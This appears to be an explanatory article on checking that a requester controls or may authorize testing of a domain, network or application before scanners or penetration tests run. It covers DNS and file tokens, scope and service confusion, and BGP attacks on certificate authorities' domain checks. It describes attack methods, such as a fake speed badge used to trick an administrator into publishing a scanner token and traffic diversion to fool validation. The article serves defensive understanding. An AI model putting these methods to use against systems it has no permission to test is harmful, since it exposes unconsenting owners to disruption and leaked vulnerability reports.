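# Verifying that a target belongs to the requester before security tools run against it

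## What has to be established before a security tool is run

Security testing means probing a computer system for weaknesses as an attacker would, so that the people responsible for it can repair them first. Vulnerability scanners are programs that look for known flaws, penetration testers are people who try to break in, and AI agents increasingly do some of both. Every test starts when someone (the requester) asks for tools to be run against a target, which may be a domain, a network address, an application or a building. Before the tools run, somebody has to find out whether the requester is allowed to have that target tested. Scanning companies usually ask the requester to place a code in the target's settings or web files, network operators consult registries of addresses, consultants work from signed letters, and companies that invite outside researchers publish lists of what those researchers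 may attack.

### What the tools do to a target

A scan usually begins with discovery, the search for machines that are switched on and reachable. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes passive discovery, in which a tool only listens to traffic already on the network, from active discovery, in which it sends packets to machines and studies the replies. Some of those packets are deliberately malformed, because different operating systems respond to them differently and can be identified that way. A port scanner then tries the numbered ports at which a machine accepts connections (port 80, for instance, usually means a web server) and may record the banner that a program sends to anyone who connects, which often includes the product and version. A vulnerability scanner then compares what it finds with a database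 of known flaws. It may also send attack patterns and check whether the responses match those of a vulnerable system.

Penetration testing goes further than a vulnerability assessment, which stops short of exploiting what it finds, according to *Test and verify security* from the New South Wales government's Digital NSW. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, defines penetration testing as an attempt to breach a system's security with "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might" use. If a scanner reported that a login form looks open to a database attack, a penetration tester would carry out the attack to see whether it returned customer records. Several minor flaws can combine into a serious one, and NIST regards penetration testing as the more reliable way to find out whether they do.

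All of these techniques can harm the target. High-volume discovery can slow a network or make it drop packets, and some scans crash older systems. Custom packets can cause a denial of service, in which the machine stops responding to its real users. Many vulnerability scanners include optional denial-of-service tests, which an inexperienced operator may leave switched on. NIST mostly recommends reducing these risks through planning, by scanning at night or on weekends, switching off the dangerous tests, and considering whether to warn the administrators who will see the alarms.

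An owner can take those precautions. A stranger whose server receives the same packets has had no chance to choose the time, make a backup or warn the night shift, and has no number to call to stop the test. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* compares a penetration test to a health check at the doctor's, which is a fair comparison as long as the system's owner arranged the test.

Probely's *Domains*, a page for developers who use its scanner, says that a scan sends so many requests that the target may treat them as an attack and cause the scan to fail. Detectify, which also sells scans, gives a different reason in *Asset Verification* for checking the requester first: the tests are likely to find sensitive information, and the report goes to whoever ordered them. A scan that doesn't disrupt the target can therefore still do harm if its report gives a stranger a list of the target's vulnerabilities.

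### Authorization in law

Under the main US and UK computer-crime statutes, whether an act is a crime can depend on whether the person had authorization. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorization and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer", which covers almost any machine on the internet. The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* prohibits unauthorised access, as well as unauthorised acts committed with intent to impair a computer's operation or recklessness about impairing it. Both offences require the person to know that the access or act is unauthorised.

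In the US, a person commits an offence if they intentionally access a protected computer without authorization and, as a result, cause damage and loss, even if they meant to cause neither. Loss includes the victim's reasonable costs of responding and assessing the damage, so an investigation by the victim's staff counts towards it. In the UK, a scanning company deceived by a requester may lack the requester's guilty knowledge, but its scan can still take down a stranger's server.

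The UK government plans to relax the Computer Misuse Act slightly, and in May 2026 it put reform of the Act into a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, people briefed on the plans said the proposed legal defence would cover only scans of internet-facing systems by accredited British researchers who do the work themselves and stop as soon as they find a flaw. About 300 people hold the accreditation. The proposals did not address whether a scan by an AI agent could count as the researcher's own.

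### Control, ownership and permission

People who ask whether a target "belongs to" the requester tend to conflate who controls it, who owns it, and who may permit the test.

Control is the technical ability to change something about the target, such as its web files or domain settings. Ownership is a legal matter, and one website often has several owners, since the domain, hardware, software and data can each belong to someone different. Permission is consent to the test from everyone entitled to give it.

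A bakery might pay a freelance designer to look after its website. The designer has the passwords and controls the site, the bakery holds the domain, and a hosting company owns the machine. If a scanning service requires a small change to the site as proof, the designer can quickly make it, even if the bakery doesn't know about the scan. The bakery's manager can agree to a test of the site but may not know how to make the change. The manager also can't agree on behalf of the hosting company, whose machine may hold other customers' websites.

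In UK law, authorisation depends on entitlement rather than ownership as such. Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and lacks consent to it from anyone who is. For other acts, consent has to come from a person who has responsibility for the computer and is entitled to decide whether the act may be done. The kind of access matters to testers because consent to a scan for outdated software is not obviously consent to copy the customer database. On this wording, one entitled person's consent can be enough. But where several firms share a machine, each may be entitled to decide only about its own part, and a test can affect all the parts at once, so full permission requires consent from everyone concerned. The US statute is less helpful because it defines "exceeds authorized access"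 but not "without authorization".

Scanning companies generally infer permission to test a domain from evidence that the customer controls it. Loureiro, in *Why do we require you to verify the ownership of a domain?*, a help page for the scanner Snyk API & Web, asks customers to prove that a domain is theirs and takes this as proof that they are allowed to test it. Customers usually demonstrate control by placing a token (a unique value that the service issues) where only someone with access could put it. The service then infers ownership from control, and permission from ownership. Both inferences are sound for a small firm that runs its own website, since the same few people hold the passwords, the domain and the authority to decide. They are weaker when suppliers, contractors or parent companies are involved. Detectify words its requirement more carefully, saying that customers must verify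 that they own the assets "or are allowed to test them", though the usual proof is again a token.

Loureiro also describes a sensible arrangement in which customers can run only a superficial scan of a website's encryption, headers and cookies until they verify that the site belongs to them. They can run heavier tests after that.

### Names, addresses and shared systems

Most of the difficulty comes from how the internet connects names to machines. The example here is a fictional clothing retailer, Pellworth. Internet standards reserve names ending in ".example" and a few ranges of addresses for documentation, so none of the names or addresses below leads to a real company.

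A *domain* is a name that someone registers and renews, such as pellworth.example. The holder can create *subdomains* beneath it, such as shop.pellworth.example, without asking anyone.

The *Domain Name System* (DNS) is the directory computers use to look up what a name points to. Whoever manages a domain's DNS account publishes its records there. An address record gives the IP address, the number to which packets for that name are sent. A *TXT record* holds free text for other computers to read. A *CNAME record* makes one name an alias for another, so the lookup continues at the second name, which often belongs to a supplier. Both TXT and CNAME records can carry proof of control, and Aikido's *Domain Verification* offers customers either option before a penetration test.

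An *IP address block* is a run of consecutive addresses that one organization holds. The block 192.0.2.0/24, for example, contains the 256 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255.

A *content delivery network* (CDN) is a company that stores copies of its customers' pages on servers in many places and answers visitors on the customers' behalf. A single CDN address may serve many unrelated customers. *Cloud tenancy* is renting virtual servers or storage on a provider's hardware, usually alongside other tenants. When a tenant gives up a server, the server's address can pass to the next tenant.

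A requester usually gives a tester a name, but the packets go to an IP address, which may belong to a different organization than the name does.

### A retailer with eight assets

Suppose Pellworth's security manager asks for a test of "everything we have on the internet", and a discovery tool returns eight entries.

| Asset | Name | Where the name leads | Who runs what answers |
|---|---|---|---|
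| Main site | pellworth.example | 192.0.2.10, in Pellworth's own block | Pellworth |
| Shop | shop.pellworth.example | Alias for a CDN name, at 203.0.113.80 | The CDN, with Pellworth's server behind it |
| API | api.pellworth.example | 198.51.100.24, a cloud provider's address | Pellworth, on the provider's hardware |
| Help desk | help.pellworth.example | Alias for a name at a software vendor | The vendor |
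| Payment page | pay.pellworth.example | Alias for a name at a payment processor | The processor |
| Old campaign | summer.pellworth.example | Alias for a page at a web service that Pellworth stopped using | Nobody at present |
| Subsidiary | tarndale.example | 198.51.100.77, a hosting company's address | The subsidiary's IT contractor |
| Similar name | pelworth.example | 203.0.113.9 | A stranger |

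The name, machine and address block of the main site all belong to Pellworth, but a tester who has only an email from the security manager does not know that yet. The tester needs some record of who holds the block, and some reason to think the manager can speak for the company.

Pellworth owns the shop's pages, but test traffic reaches the CDN's servers first, and overloading them could slow other retailers' shops. The API, through which Pellworth's phone app exchanges data with its systems, runs on a virtual server that also shares hardware with other customers. Pellworth controls everything inside that virtual server today, but if it gives the server up next week, a scan of 198.51.100.24 may reach another tenant's system.

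The help desk is under Pellworth's domain, and Pellworth can redirect or delete the name. It may also have an administrator account that lets it change the logo or perhaps upload a file. But the vendor wrote and runs the software, possibly in a single installation that also holds complaints from other firms' customers. Pellworth has even less control over the payment page, where shoppers enter their card numbers, and a mistake there could interrupt payments for every merchant that uses the processor. Both names are in Pellworth's DNS, as the main site's is, so a check of only the parent domain cannot distinguish these two services from the main site.

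Pellworth closed the web service account for its old campaign page but forgot to delete the alias. If the service lets new customers claim names that others have abandoned, a stranger can take this one and publish pages under Pellworth's domain. A tester would then have proof that Pellworth controls the name, even though the stranger controls the pages served there.

Pellworth bought the shares of Tarndale, a shoe company, last year, but Tarndale is still a separate company with its own directors. Its IT contractor has never dealt with Pellworth's security manager. Whether a parent company's consent covers a subsidiary's systems depends on arrangements that DNS does not record.

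The last entry, pelworth.example, differs from Pellworth's own name by one letter. It might belong to a family called Pelworth, or to a fraudster who has copied the shop. Pellworth would badly want to know what is on a fraudster's server, but that gives it no right to test it. NIST gives similar advice about unknown wireless devices near an office, which may belong to a visitor or a neighbour. It recommends locating them but generally not scanning them actively. A tester, or a program working through the list, may mistake pelworth.example for one of Pellworth's domains because it looks far more like one than tarndale.example does.

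## Website scanners that ask for a token in DNS or on the web server

Scanning companies usually use domain control validation to check whether a customer controls a website. The company gives the customer a token to publish somewhere outsiders should not be able to edit, such as the domain's DNS records or the website's top folder, and then checks that the token is there. Certificate authorities, office-software providers and code-hosting services run much the same check before providing services for a domain.

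### From token to verified domain

Suppose Pellworth's security manager wants to scan the main site with Snyk API & Web, a scanner formerly called Probely. Probely's *How to create and verify a target domain* describes the exchange between customer and service for developers who want to automate it.

The manager first adds pellworth.example to the company's account. The service replies with an entry for the domain that contains an identifier, a new token and a field called "verified", which reads "false". The manager then has to publish the token, or more likely has to ask whoever looks after the website or the DNS account to do it. In DNS, the result would look like this:

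```
pellworth.example.   IN   TXT   "Probely=7c1f0e52-93ab-4d06-8e41-5b2f6a90d3c7"
```

This line attaches text to the name pellworth.example ("IN" stands for internet). The text consists of the service's name, an equals sign and the token, following the format in Probely's *How to validate the ownership of a target using DNS*.

When the manager clicks "Verify", the service looks up the TXT records at that name and compares them with the token it issued. If one matches, the service changes "verified" to "true" and stores the date and the method. Pellworth's account can then run full scans of the domain. If none match, the manager gets the message "Token not found". According to Snyk's *Troubleshoot domain verification with DNS*, this may only mean that the new record has not spread yet. DNS servers keep copies of earlier answers for a while, and Snyk tells customers to allow up to 48 hours.

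The customer can also publish the token in three other ways:

- For a CNAME record, the service supplies both a new name to create under the domain and the address that it should point to, as Snyk's *Verify with DNS CNAME record* explains.
- For a root file, the customer uploads a small text file to the website's top folder, so that anyone can open it at an address like pellworth.example/filename.txt without logging in. Snyk's *Verify with TXT file* lists firewalls and stray hidden characters among the usual reasons for failure.
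- For a meta tag, the customer pastes a line of HTML into the head section of the home page, where visitors don't see it. The tag in Snyk's *Verify with meta tag* has the name "snyk-site-verification".

DNS doesn't allow a TXT record on a name that is already an alias, as Snyk's *Verify with DNS TXT record* warns. Pellworth's shop address, shop.pellworth.example, is an alias for a CDN name, so the manager would have to use one of the other three methods there.

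### Why a public token is still proof

Anyone on the internet can look up a TXT record, so a token stops being secret as soon as the customer publishes it. *Domain Control Validation using DNS* (Sahib, Huque and colleagues, 2026), draft guidance for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, explains why the check still works. It argues that the proof lies in the causal link between the service generating a particular value and that value appearing at a particular place in the domain. If the value is unguessable, it could hardly have got there unless the person who received it could edit the domain's records or persuaded someone else to do so.

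If a competitor copies Pellworth's token from DNS, opens an account with the same scanner and adds pellworth.example as a target, the scanner issues the competitor a new token and looks for that one. The copied token is useless, and the competitor cannot publish the new one.

This depends on the service recording which account received which token. If a service accepted any record that began with its name, or gave the same token to everyone who asked about the same domain, the competitor could pass the check using Pellworth's record. Sahib and colleagues therefore require the service to check for the exact token it gave that user for that domain. If Detectify detects that an asset already has a verification in place, it asks the customer only to confirm ownership. This is safe as long as the earlier verification was the same customer's.

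The token also has to be long enough. If a scanner used random four-digit codes, the competitor could keep requesting new codes until one matched the one already in Pellworth's DNS, which would take about 10,000 requests on average. The sample token in Probely's guide has the format of a standard identifier with 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. A million requests would have roughly a 2 in 10³¹ chance of producing a particular value.

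### What each kind of proof shows

A token in a TXT or CNAME record shows that the requester can edit at least part of the domain's DNS zone, the set of records that one DNS account manages. Someone who can edit the whole zone can usually point the domain's names at different machines, but the token doesn't show who runs the machines they point to now.

A file in the top folder shows that the requester can write to whatever server responds at that one hostname. A meta tag shows only that the requester can edit the home page, which a marketing employee can do in many companies. The freelance designer who maintains the bakery's website could pass both checks, but might fail the DNS check if the bakery's manager kept the password for the domain account.

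Pellworth could pass the DNS check for its help desk, and it could also pass the meta-tag check if the vendor's software lets administrators edit the page header. Neither check would provide any information about the vendor whose software the scanner is about to attack.

The choice of method also affects how many people hear about the test. Astra, another scanning company, recommends the file because, according to its *How to Verify Ownership of a Target*, the check is instant and leaves less room for error, especially where a separate team manages DNS. This is convenient for the customer, but it can leave out the DNS team, which may include the only person who knows that someone else owns the payment page. Aikido accepts a file only for its AI penetration tests, and suggests it to customers who don't control DNS but can put files on the site. Aikido therefore allows an additional, narrower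 form of proof for its more intrusive service. There is a case for this, because the file is on the application to be tested, whereas a company that has never seen the application may manage the DNS record.

Some customers can't put a token in any of the standard places. Supabase, for example, rents databases and file storage to app developers and gives each project an address under supabase.co. In *Manual Domain Verification Request*, a post on Zoom's developer forum, one such developer asks Zoom to approve supabase.co by hand because they can't add a TXT record, file or meta tag to a domain that belongs to Supabase.

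Aikido has a special procedure for these customers. According to Aikido's *Supabase*, the customer saves the code in a file called aikido.txt, uploads it to a public storage bucket (a folder that anyone can read) and pastes the file's address into Aikido. This shows that the customer can put a file in one bucket. If the app lets ordinary users upload pictures to that bucket, one of them might be able to do the same.

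### What four scanning companies accept

The companies differ mainly in what a customer may do before the check and what happens when the check can't work. F5, a network and security company that also sells automated penetration tests, describes its rules in *Verify Application in Web App Scanning*. Snyk describes the rules for Snyk API & Web in *Verify domain ownership*.

| Company | Where the token may go | Before verification | After verification | If no method works |
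|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectify | Root file, TXT | No scans | Customer may remove the file or record | Staff assist |
| Snyk | TXT, CNAME, root file, meta tag | Superficial "Lightning" scans of websites | Customer may remove the TXT record, file or tag | Support assists |
| Aikido | TXT, CNAME; root file for AI penetration tests | No scans | Not stated | Not stated |
| F5 | TXT at the top of the domain, root file | No penetration tests, but discovery of services | Customer may remove the file or record | Account manager or engineer assists |

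F5's discovery service, Recon, needs only a domain name. F5's *Web App Scanning Overview* says that Recon searches more than 50 sources to find the web servers under a domain, identifies their software and known vulnerabilities, and looks up who holds each IP address. Most of this information comes from third parties, though F5 also sends a few requests to each server and says that they won't disrupt anything. The steps in F5's *Set Up a New Domain in Web App Scanning* include no proof of ownership, so a customer could apparently order a map of a competitor's servers. The traffic would do no harm, and a determined competitor could collect much of the information elsewhere, but a ready-made list of outdated software would still help an attacker.

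Manual verification is mostly a fallback, but some targets can't be verified any other way. Detectify lets customers verify a single IP address with a file, but its staff verify ranges of addresses. Astra verifies every API target by hand, usually within 12 to 24 hours. An API may have no home page or folder for files. None of these companies' instructions list the evidence that staff require. Careful staff could ask for a letter from the hosting company, which would provide evidence that a token can't, but hurried staff might accept an email from a plausible address, which would make manual verification the weakest method.

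The companies also differ in what they take a successful check to mean. Aikido tells customers that verification "grants permission to scan" the assets associated with the domain. Invicti, another scanner, says that customers are authorized to scan a site once the green "Verified" button appears, but also that scanning without the owner's authorization is illegal and that it accepts no responsibility for such scans. Passing a scanner's check can't supply the owner's consent, so Pensar, a penetration-testing service, words it better in *Verifying Domains*, which says that verification "provides evidence of authorization".

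### The IETF's draft guidance

Each company designed its own version of the check, and the IETF's working group on DNS operations has been trying to make them more consistent. A predecessor of the current draft, the IETF's *Domain Verification Techniques*, dates from March 2022. Version 13 of the current draft came out in June 2026 and was still the latest in October. The working group intends to publish the draft as a "Best Current Practice", but it still needed revision and the chairs' approval to proceed. It expires on 24 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it. The draft binds nobody, but it is more specific than anything the scanning companies publish.

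The companion document *A Survey of Domain Control Validation Techniques using DNS* (Sahib, Huque and colleagues, July 2026) collects examples of current practice without recommending any. Google Workspace uses a 68-character text string at the name it is checking. GitHub uses a separate name that begins with "_github-challenge-" and the customer's organization name, and its token expires after seven days. DocuSign asks for a CNAME record whose name is a random 32-digit value.

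The draft itself recommends a TXT record with its own name. If a fictional company called Examplescan followed the advice, Pellworth's record might look like this:

```
_examplescan-challenge.pellworth.example.   IN   TXT   "token=9be4f07a61c25d38e0f7 expiry=2026-11-30"
```

The token may be a random value, a value the service computes from account details with a secret key, or a web address that identifies the request. In each case it must be unique enough to show that it appeared in DNS or on the web server because the service issued it. If the token forms part of a DNS name, a case-insensitive encoding is recommended, because DNS does not distinguish uppercase from lowercase letters.

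The separate name lets the service request only the record at _examplescan-challenge.pellworth.example. If it looked up TXT records at pellworth.example, it would receive all of them, including those for every other service Pellworth uses, and have to search for its own. Pellworth's DNS administrator can also let the security team add records under the separate name without giving it control of the whole zone. The recommended form also solves the shop's problem, because _examplescan-challenge.shop.pellworth.example is a different name from the alias and can hold a TXT record. Detectify, Snyk and F5 still put their TXT records at the name being verified. Pensar comes closer to the advice, with a name that begins with "_pensar".

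Expiry is harder to apply to scanners. Sahib and colleagues distinguish one-off validation, in which the customer may delete the record once the service has checked it, from persistent validation, in which the record stays and the service rechecks it periodically. They consider one-off validation suitable for a single action, such as issuing a certificate. A persistent record is limited proof, because its continued presence may only mean that somebody forgot to remove it or that a new owner copied it from the old records. But the domain's administrator can withdraw by deleting the record, and the service will detect the deletion at its next check.

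Detectify, Snyk and F5 tell customers that they can delete the record after a successful check. The customer then proves control only once, but the account may go on scanning for years. If Pellworth sold pellworth.example, the buyer would find no record to delete and might not know that a scanner had ever been used. Probely's sample response has a field for the date of verification but none for an expiry date. The target can change between its verification and the test, and requiring a new token every few months would shorten this check-to-use gap. Sahib and colleagues suggest that services may watch for changes of ownership and ask for a new token when they detect a change.

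There is one good reason for deleting old records, which is that outsiders can read them to find out which services a company uses.

Some companies delegate repeated checks to avoid the work. Pellworth could create a CNAME record that points from the challenge name to a name in its CDN's zone, and the CDN could then publish each new token there without access to Pellworth's DNS account. The survey by Sahib and colleagues shows Akamai, Cloudflare, Fastly and others doing this for certificates. A scanner that followed such an alias would be checking whether the CDN had published the token. Sahib and colleagues therefore require the intermediary to keep a record of which customer controls which domain.

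The draft also lists six hazards. The first five can lead a service to accept a user whom the domain's administrator never approved, and the sixth can give a service or an intermediary unintended control over part of the domain.

1. A matching token is already in the domain before the service issues it, so its presence proves nothing.
2. A token issued to one user works for another, or a domain's new owner gets into the previous owner's data. With a scanner, that data would include the list of vulnerabilities.
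3. An attacker forges the DNS answer, so the service sees a record that was never in the domain. Certificate authorities face the same attacks and have had to check domains from several places at once.
4. The administrator adds a record by mistake or forgets to remove one.
5. The service grants more than the administrator meant to approve, because they understood the scope of the record differently.
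6. The record's name also works as an ordinary host name, so a service could run something there. The underscore at the start of the recommended names prevents this.

### Scope confusion

A DNS record at pellworth.example could approve a scan of that name alone, every name immediately under it (a wildcard), or the whole domain and everything beneath it. According to Sahib and colleagues, no existing DNS check for general internet services indicates in the record which scope is meant. The DNS administrator and the service may each be sure of what the record means but interpret it differently.

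Scanners commonly accept proof of control over a domain as proof for all its subdomains. If a customer wants to test customerportal.acmeinc.com, F5 asks for proof of control over acmeinc.com and then automatically verifies any other application under that domain. Probely also verifies a subdomain automatically if the customer has already verified its parent. Fortinet's *Asset Authorization* describes the same rule for the company's scanner, and AWS follows it too.

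At Pellworth, this could go wrong even if everyone acts in good faith. The web team wants to scan the main site and asks the DNS administrator for a TXT record. The administrator knows that the main site is Pellworth's own and adds the record. The team's account can now also scan the shop, the API, the help desk, the payment page and the old campaign page. A new employee who sees pay.pellworth.example marked as verified may assume that someone checked with the payment processor.

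F5's options could add these names automatically. Recon has a setting that creates an entry in the penetration-testing service for every service it finds under a domain, though F5 recommends leaving it off unless the customer is sure how many there are. If that setting is on and the parent domain is verified, the vendor's help desk could be listed as a verified application before anyone had considered it. Recon also reports who holds each IP address, which may suggest to the customer that the help desk is hosted elsewhere, but F5's verification steps don't require anyone to check.

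Asking for verification of the parent domain is useful because the team that runs one portal then has to involve whoever manages the whole domain, and that person is more likely to know what else is there. Whoever controls pellworth.example also controls the names beneath it, but does not necessarily control the machines those names point to.

The check works much better for separate domains. Detectify sells a feature that suggests other domains a customer may own, but admits in *Introducing Apex Discovery to secure every domain you actually own* that a machine can't prove ownership with complete certainty. Customers therefore have to confirm each suggestion and then verify it. If the feature suggested pelworth.example, a hasty manager at Pellworth might well confirm it, but could not publish a token in a stranger's domain. For tarndale.example, the subsidiary's IT contractor would have to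 publish the token, which would at least involve Tarndale's own people, even if the contractor had no authority to agree to a test.

The same risk is greater on shared domains. A hosting company may give each customer a name under its own domain, such as bakery.hosting.example. If it also lets customers create names that begin with an underscore, one of them could claim _examplescan-challenge.hosting.example and publish a token there. A scanner that read the record as covering the whole domain would let that customer scan every other customer's site. Sahib and colleagues recommend extra checks for such domains, many of which appear on the Public Suffix List, a volunteer-run register. Services should also refuse to verify endings such as ".co.uk".

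For ordinary domains, they suggest that services put the scope in the record's name and explain it in their public documentation. Examplescan might use "_examplescan-host-challenge" for one name and "_examplescan-domain-challenge" for everything under it. They considered marking the scope in the record's text instead, but a service might ignore a marking it didn't recognize. An attacker could then add "this host only" to reassure the administrator and still be verified for the whole domain.

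Clearer names would have stopped the web team from getting the payment page along with the main site, but Pellworth could still publish a host-only record for pay.pellworth.example, since it owns the domain and can add the record through the DNS account.

### Service confusion

Service confusion requires deception. Suppose a fraudster offers online shops a free badge that rates the speed of their websites, and Pellworth's web administrator signs up.

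1. The fraudster opens an account with a scanning company and adds pellworth.example as a target.
2. The scanning company issues a token to the fraudster's account.
3. The fraudster sends the token to Pellworth's administrator as the "activation code" for the badge.
4. The administrator publishes it in a TXT record.
5. The scanning company finds the token and marks pellworth.example as verified in the fraudster's account.

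The fraudster can now order a full scan of Pellworth's website and read the report. The only error was that the administrator misunderstood what the record was for. The technical check worked correctly, since the token was unique, it went to one account, and someone with proper access added it to the domain. A longer token would not have helped, nor would protection against forged DNS answers, because the answer was genuine.

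Sahib and colleagues describe this attack with a mail service in place of the scanner. They recommend making both the company and the service obvious from the record, so that nobody can pass off one company's token as another's. Probely, Detectify and Pensar partly do this by starting their tokens with the company's name. An administrator who had asked for a speed badge might therefore question a token that begins with "detectify-verification". A file can be less informative. Detectify, for example, names its file after the verification code alone.

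A company name helps only if the administrator knows what the company does. Someone who has never heard of Probely could easily assume that it provides the badge. A name that states the purpose, such as "_examplescan-pentest-challenge", would make a false explanation harder to believe.

The record could also name the customer who asked for the scan, just as GitHub's includes the organization name. Pellworth's administrator would then see a stranger's name in a record that was supposed to be Pellworth's. But DNS records are public, and Sahib and colleagues warn against tokens that reveal who a user is. They suggest that services scramble sensitive account identifiers before publishing them. That would protect the customer's privacy, but the administrator would see only another meaningless string.

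## Certificate authorities and the attacks on their domain checks

A certificate authority (CA) issues the digital certificates that browsers use to tell the real pellworth.example from an impostor. Before issuing one, it must check that the applicant controls the domain, using much the same tokens as a scanning company. This check is called domain control validation. CAs issue millions of certificates a day, and anyone who defeats the check can impersonate a bank or a shop. Both researchers and thieves have attacked it, so CAs offer the best evidence of how well domain control validation resists attack.

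### How the ACME challenges differ from a scanner's token

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* sets the rules for these checks. The Forum is a voluntary group of CAs and browser makers, and browsers may reject certificates from a CA that ignores the rules.

Many CAs run the check through ACME, a protocol the IETF published in 2019 as RFC 8555. Software on Pellworth's server requests the certificate and publishes the token, so nobody has to copy codes into a form. The CA looks either for a file in a fixed folder on the website (the HTTP challenge) or for a TXT record at _acme-challenge.pellworth.example (the DNS challenge).

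The software combines the CA's token with a fingerprint of the ACME account's public key and publishes the result, which ties the published value to one account. A scanning company relies instead on its own records of which customer received which token. Even with ACME, a fraudster could trick an administrator into publishing the wrong value, as with the fake speed badge.

The Forum also limits how much each proof covers. If Pellworth passes a DNS check for pellworth.example, the CA may issue certificates for that name and every name beneath it. If Pellworth instead passes with a file on the main site, the CA may issue a certificate for that one name only and must check all the others separately. F5 automatically verifies the applications under a domain whichever method was used, so on this point a CA is stricter about issuing a certificate than F5 is about starting a penetration test.

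### Diverting the check to the wrong server

Some early failures were the CAs' own fault. Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues (2018) recall in *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* that the CA WoSign issued certificates to people who could show control of any port at a domain, even one above 50,000. An ordinary user of a shared machine can often open such a port. Other CAs sent confirmation emails to addresses that belonged to a domain's ordinary users rather than its administrators. Clearer rules about which ports, folders and addresses count can fix such mistakes.

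The attack that Birge-Lee and colleagues studied at Princeton University works even when the CA follows such rules. The separately run networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which address blocks they can deliver traffic to. If a network falsely announces a route to Pellworth's block, other networks may accept the announcement and send Pellworth's traffic to that network. A CA that tries to fetch the token from Pellworth's website then reaches the attacker's server, which returns the expected file.

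The researchers carried out the attack on the real internet, but only against domains they had registered for the experiment and hosted on addresses allocated to them through a research testbed. A server in Ohio acted as the victim and one in London as the attacker. While the London server was receiving the victim's traffic, the researchers asked the five leading CAs of the time (Let's Encrypt, GoDaddy, Comodo, Symantec and GlobalSign) for a certificate. All five issued one. The fastest took 35 seconds and the slowest under ten minutes, though the researchers spent much of the time in the slower cases filling in web forms. None of the five CAs checked for the token from more than one place.

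Changing the type of token would not have helped much. The researchers also diverted traffic meant for the victim's DNS server and answered the CA's lookups themselves, sending the CA to the wrong web server. An attacker who can forge DNS answers could also supply a TXT record.

Birge-Lee and colleagues collected 1.8 million certificates from public logs in 2017 and looked up the address block behind each domain. They found that 72% of the domains were in blocks of more than 256 addresses, so any network in the world could have diverted traffic to them from almost everywhere. Pellworth's main site, in a block of exactly 256, would not have been vulnerable to this. But every domain was exposed to a diversion that captures traffic from only part of the internet. In the researchers' model of how networks choose routes, an average of 70% of networks could have carried out this second kind of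 diversion against a given domain.

These figures measure exposure rather than attacks. Most fraudsters could not carry out such an attack, because it requires running a network or breaking into the equipment that connects one network to another. The figures also describe CAs as they were in 2017, before any of the defences below were in general use.

### Checking from several locations

The researchers proposed that CAs repeat each check from several places on the internet. If an attacker diverts traffic from only part of the internet, a check from Amsterdam may reach the attacker's server while one from Tokyo still reaches the real server and finds no token. The researchers added this defence to a copy of Let's Encrypt's software, along with a monitor for suspicious routes, and found that the combination worked when they relaunched their attacks.

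Let's Encrypt was already testing checks from several locations when the study came out. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, by Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, describes how the system's designers had to find sufficiently varied locations without making certificates slow to issue. The rest of the industry took longer. Hollebeek's *BGP attacks on Validation* recommended the Princeton paper to the CA/Browser Forum's validation mailing list in August 2018, the week after its presentation, but the Forum didn't adopt a requirement for checks from several locations until August 2024. The Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites incidents at two cryptocurrency services, KLAYswap and Celer Bridge, as evidence that attackers had by then diverted traffic to obtain certificates and impersonate websites.

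The Forum is phasing the requirement in. A CA performs the check from its main location and then from a minimum number of remote ones, as set out in *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, a copy of the rule:

| From | Minimum remote locations | If too many disagree with the main one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2024 | 2 (recommended) | Not stated |
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | CA may still issue |
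| 15 September 2025 | 2 | CA must refuse |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | CA must refuse |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | CA must refuse |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | CA must refuse |

With two to five remote locations, one is allowed to disagree. With the current minimum of four, an attacker has to fool the main location and at least three of the remote ones. The locations must be at least 500 km apart, and since March 2026 the ones that agree must span at least two of the five regions served by the internet's address registries. The locations can't share stored DNS answers, since one forged answer could then mislead them all. The effect on customers seems small. SwissSign, a CA, tells its customers that they don't need to change anything and may notice a slight delay.

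Checking from more locations doesn't help if the attacker diverts traffic from everywhere, because every checker then reaches the same wrong server. Networks can filter out many such diversions by comparing route announcements with signed statements from address holders. A worldwide diversion is also easier to notice because it usually cuts visitors off from the real website, though the researchers showed that an attacker can sometimes avoid this by forwarding the traffic to the real site. Their monitor makes a CA wait when the route to a domain has only just appeared, so the attacker would have to keep the diversion going for several hours, during which a network operator might notice it.

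It is harder to say how much the Forum's rule has achieved. Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023) noted in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* that little work had measured how well the defence works against real diversions, and they built a framework to measure this, including against attacks on DNS servers. But their study came out before the Forum set its minimums, so it can't show what those minimums have prevented.

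### Signed DNS answers

DNSSEC lets a domain's holder sign its DNS records so that anyone who looks them up can detect a forgery. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025) has required CAs to validate these signatures during domain checks since 15 March 2026, except for some lookups in the older email methods. The Forum's *Ballot SC100* (2026) clarified that only the main location has to do this, although the remote ones may.

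The requirement protects only domains that use DNSSEC, and the Forum acknowledged that few domains with certificates do. If Pellworth doesn't sign its records, a CA has no signature to validate and accepts the answer as before.

DNSSEC also protects a token in a TXT record better than one in a file. If the record is signed, an attacker who diverts the lookup can't produce a valid signature for a false token. With a file, the signature only confirms the website's address, and an attacker can still divert the CA's request for the file.

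Domain holders can also publish a CAA record, which names the CAs that may issue certificates for the domain. From 15 March 2027, CAs will also have to obey two other instructions in these records, one limiting issuance to a particular account and the other to particular methods of proof. Pellworth could then allow only its own account and only the DNS challenge. If it also signed its zone, an attacker could no longer get a certificate from a CA that followed the rules just by diverting traffic.

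Scanners would benefit from a similar record. Pellworth could use it to rule out scans of pay.pellworth.example in advance.

### How long an old check may count

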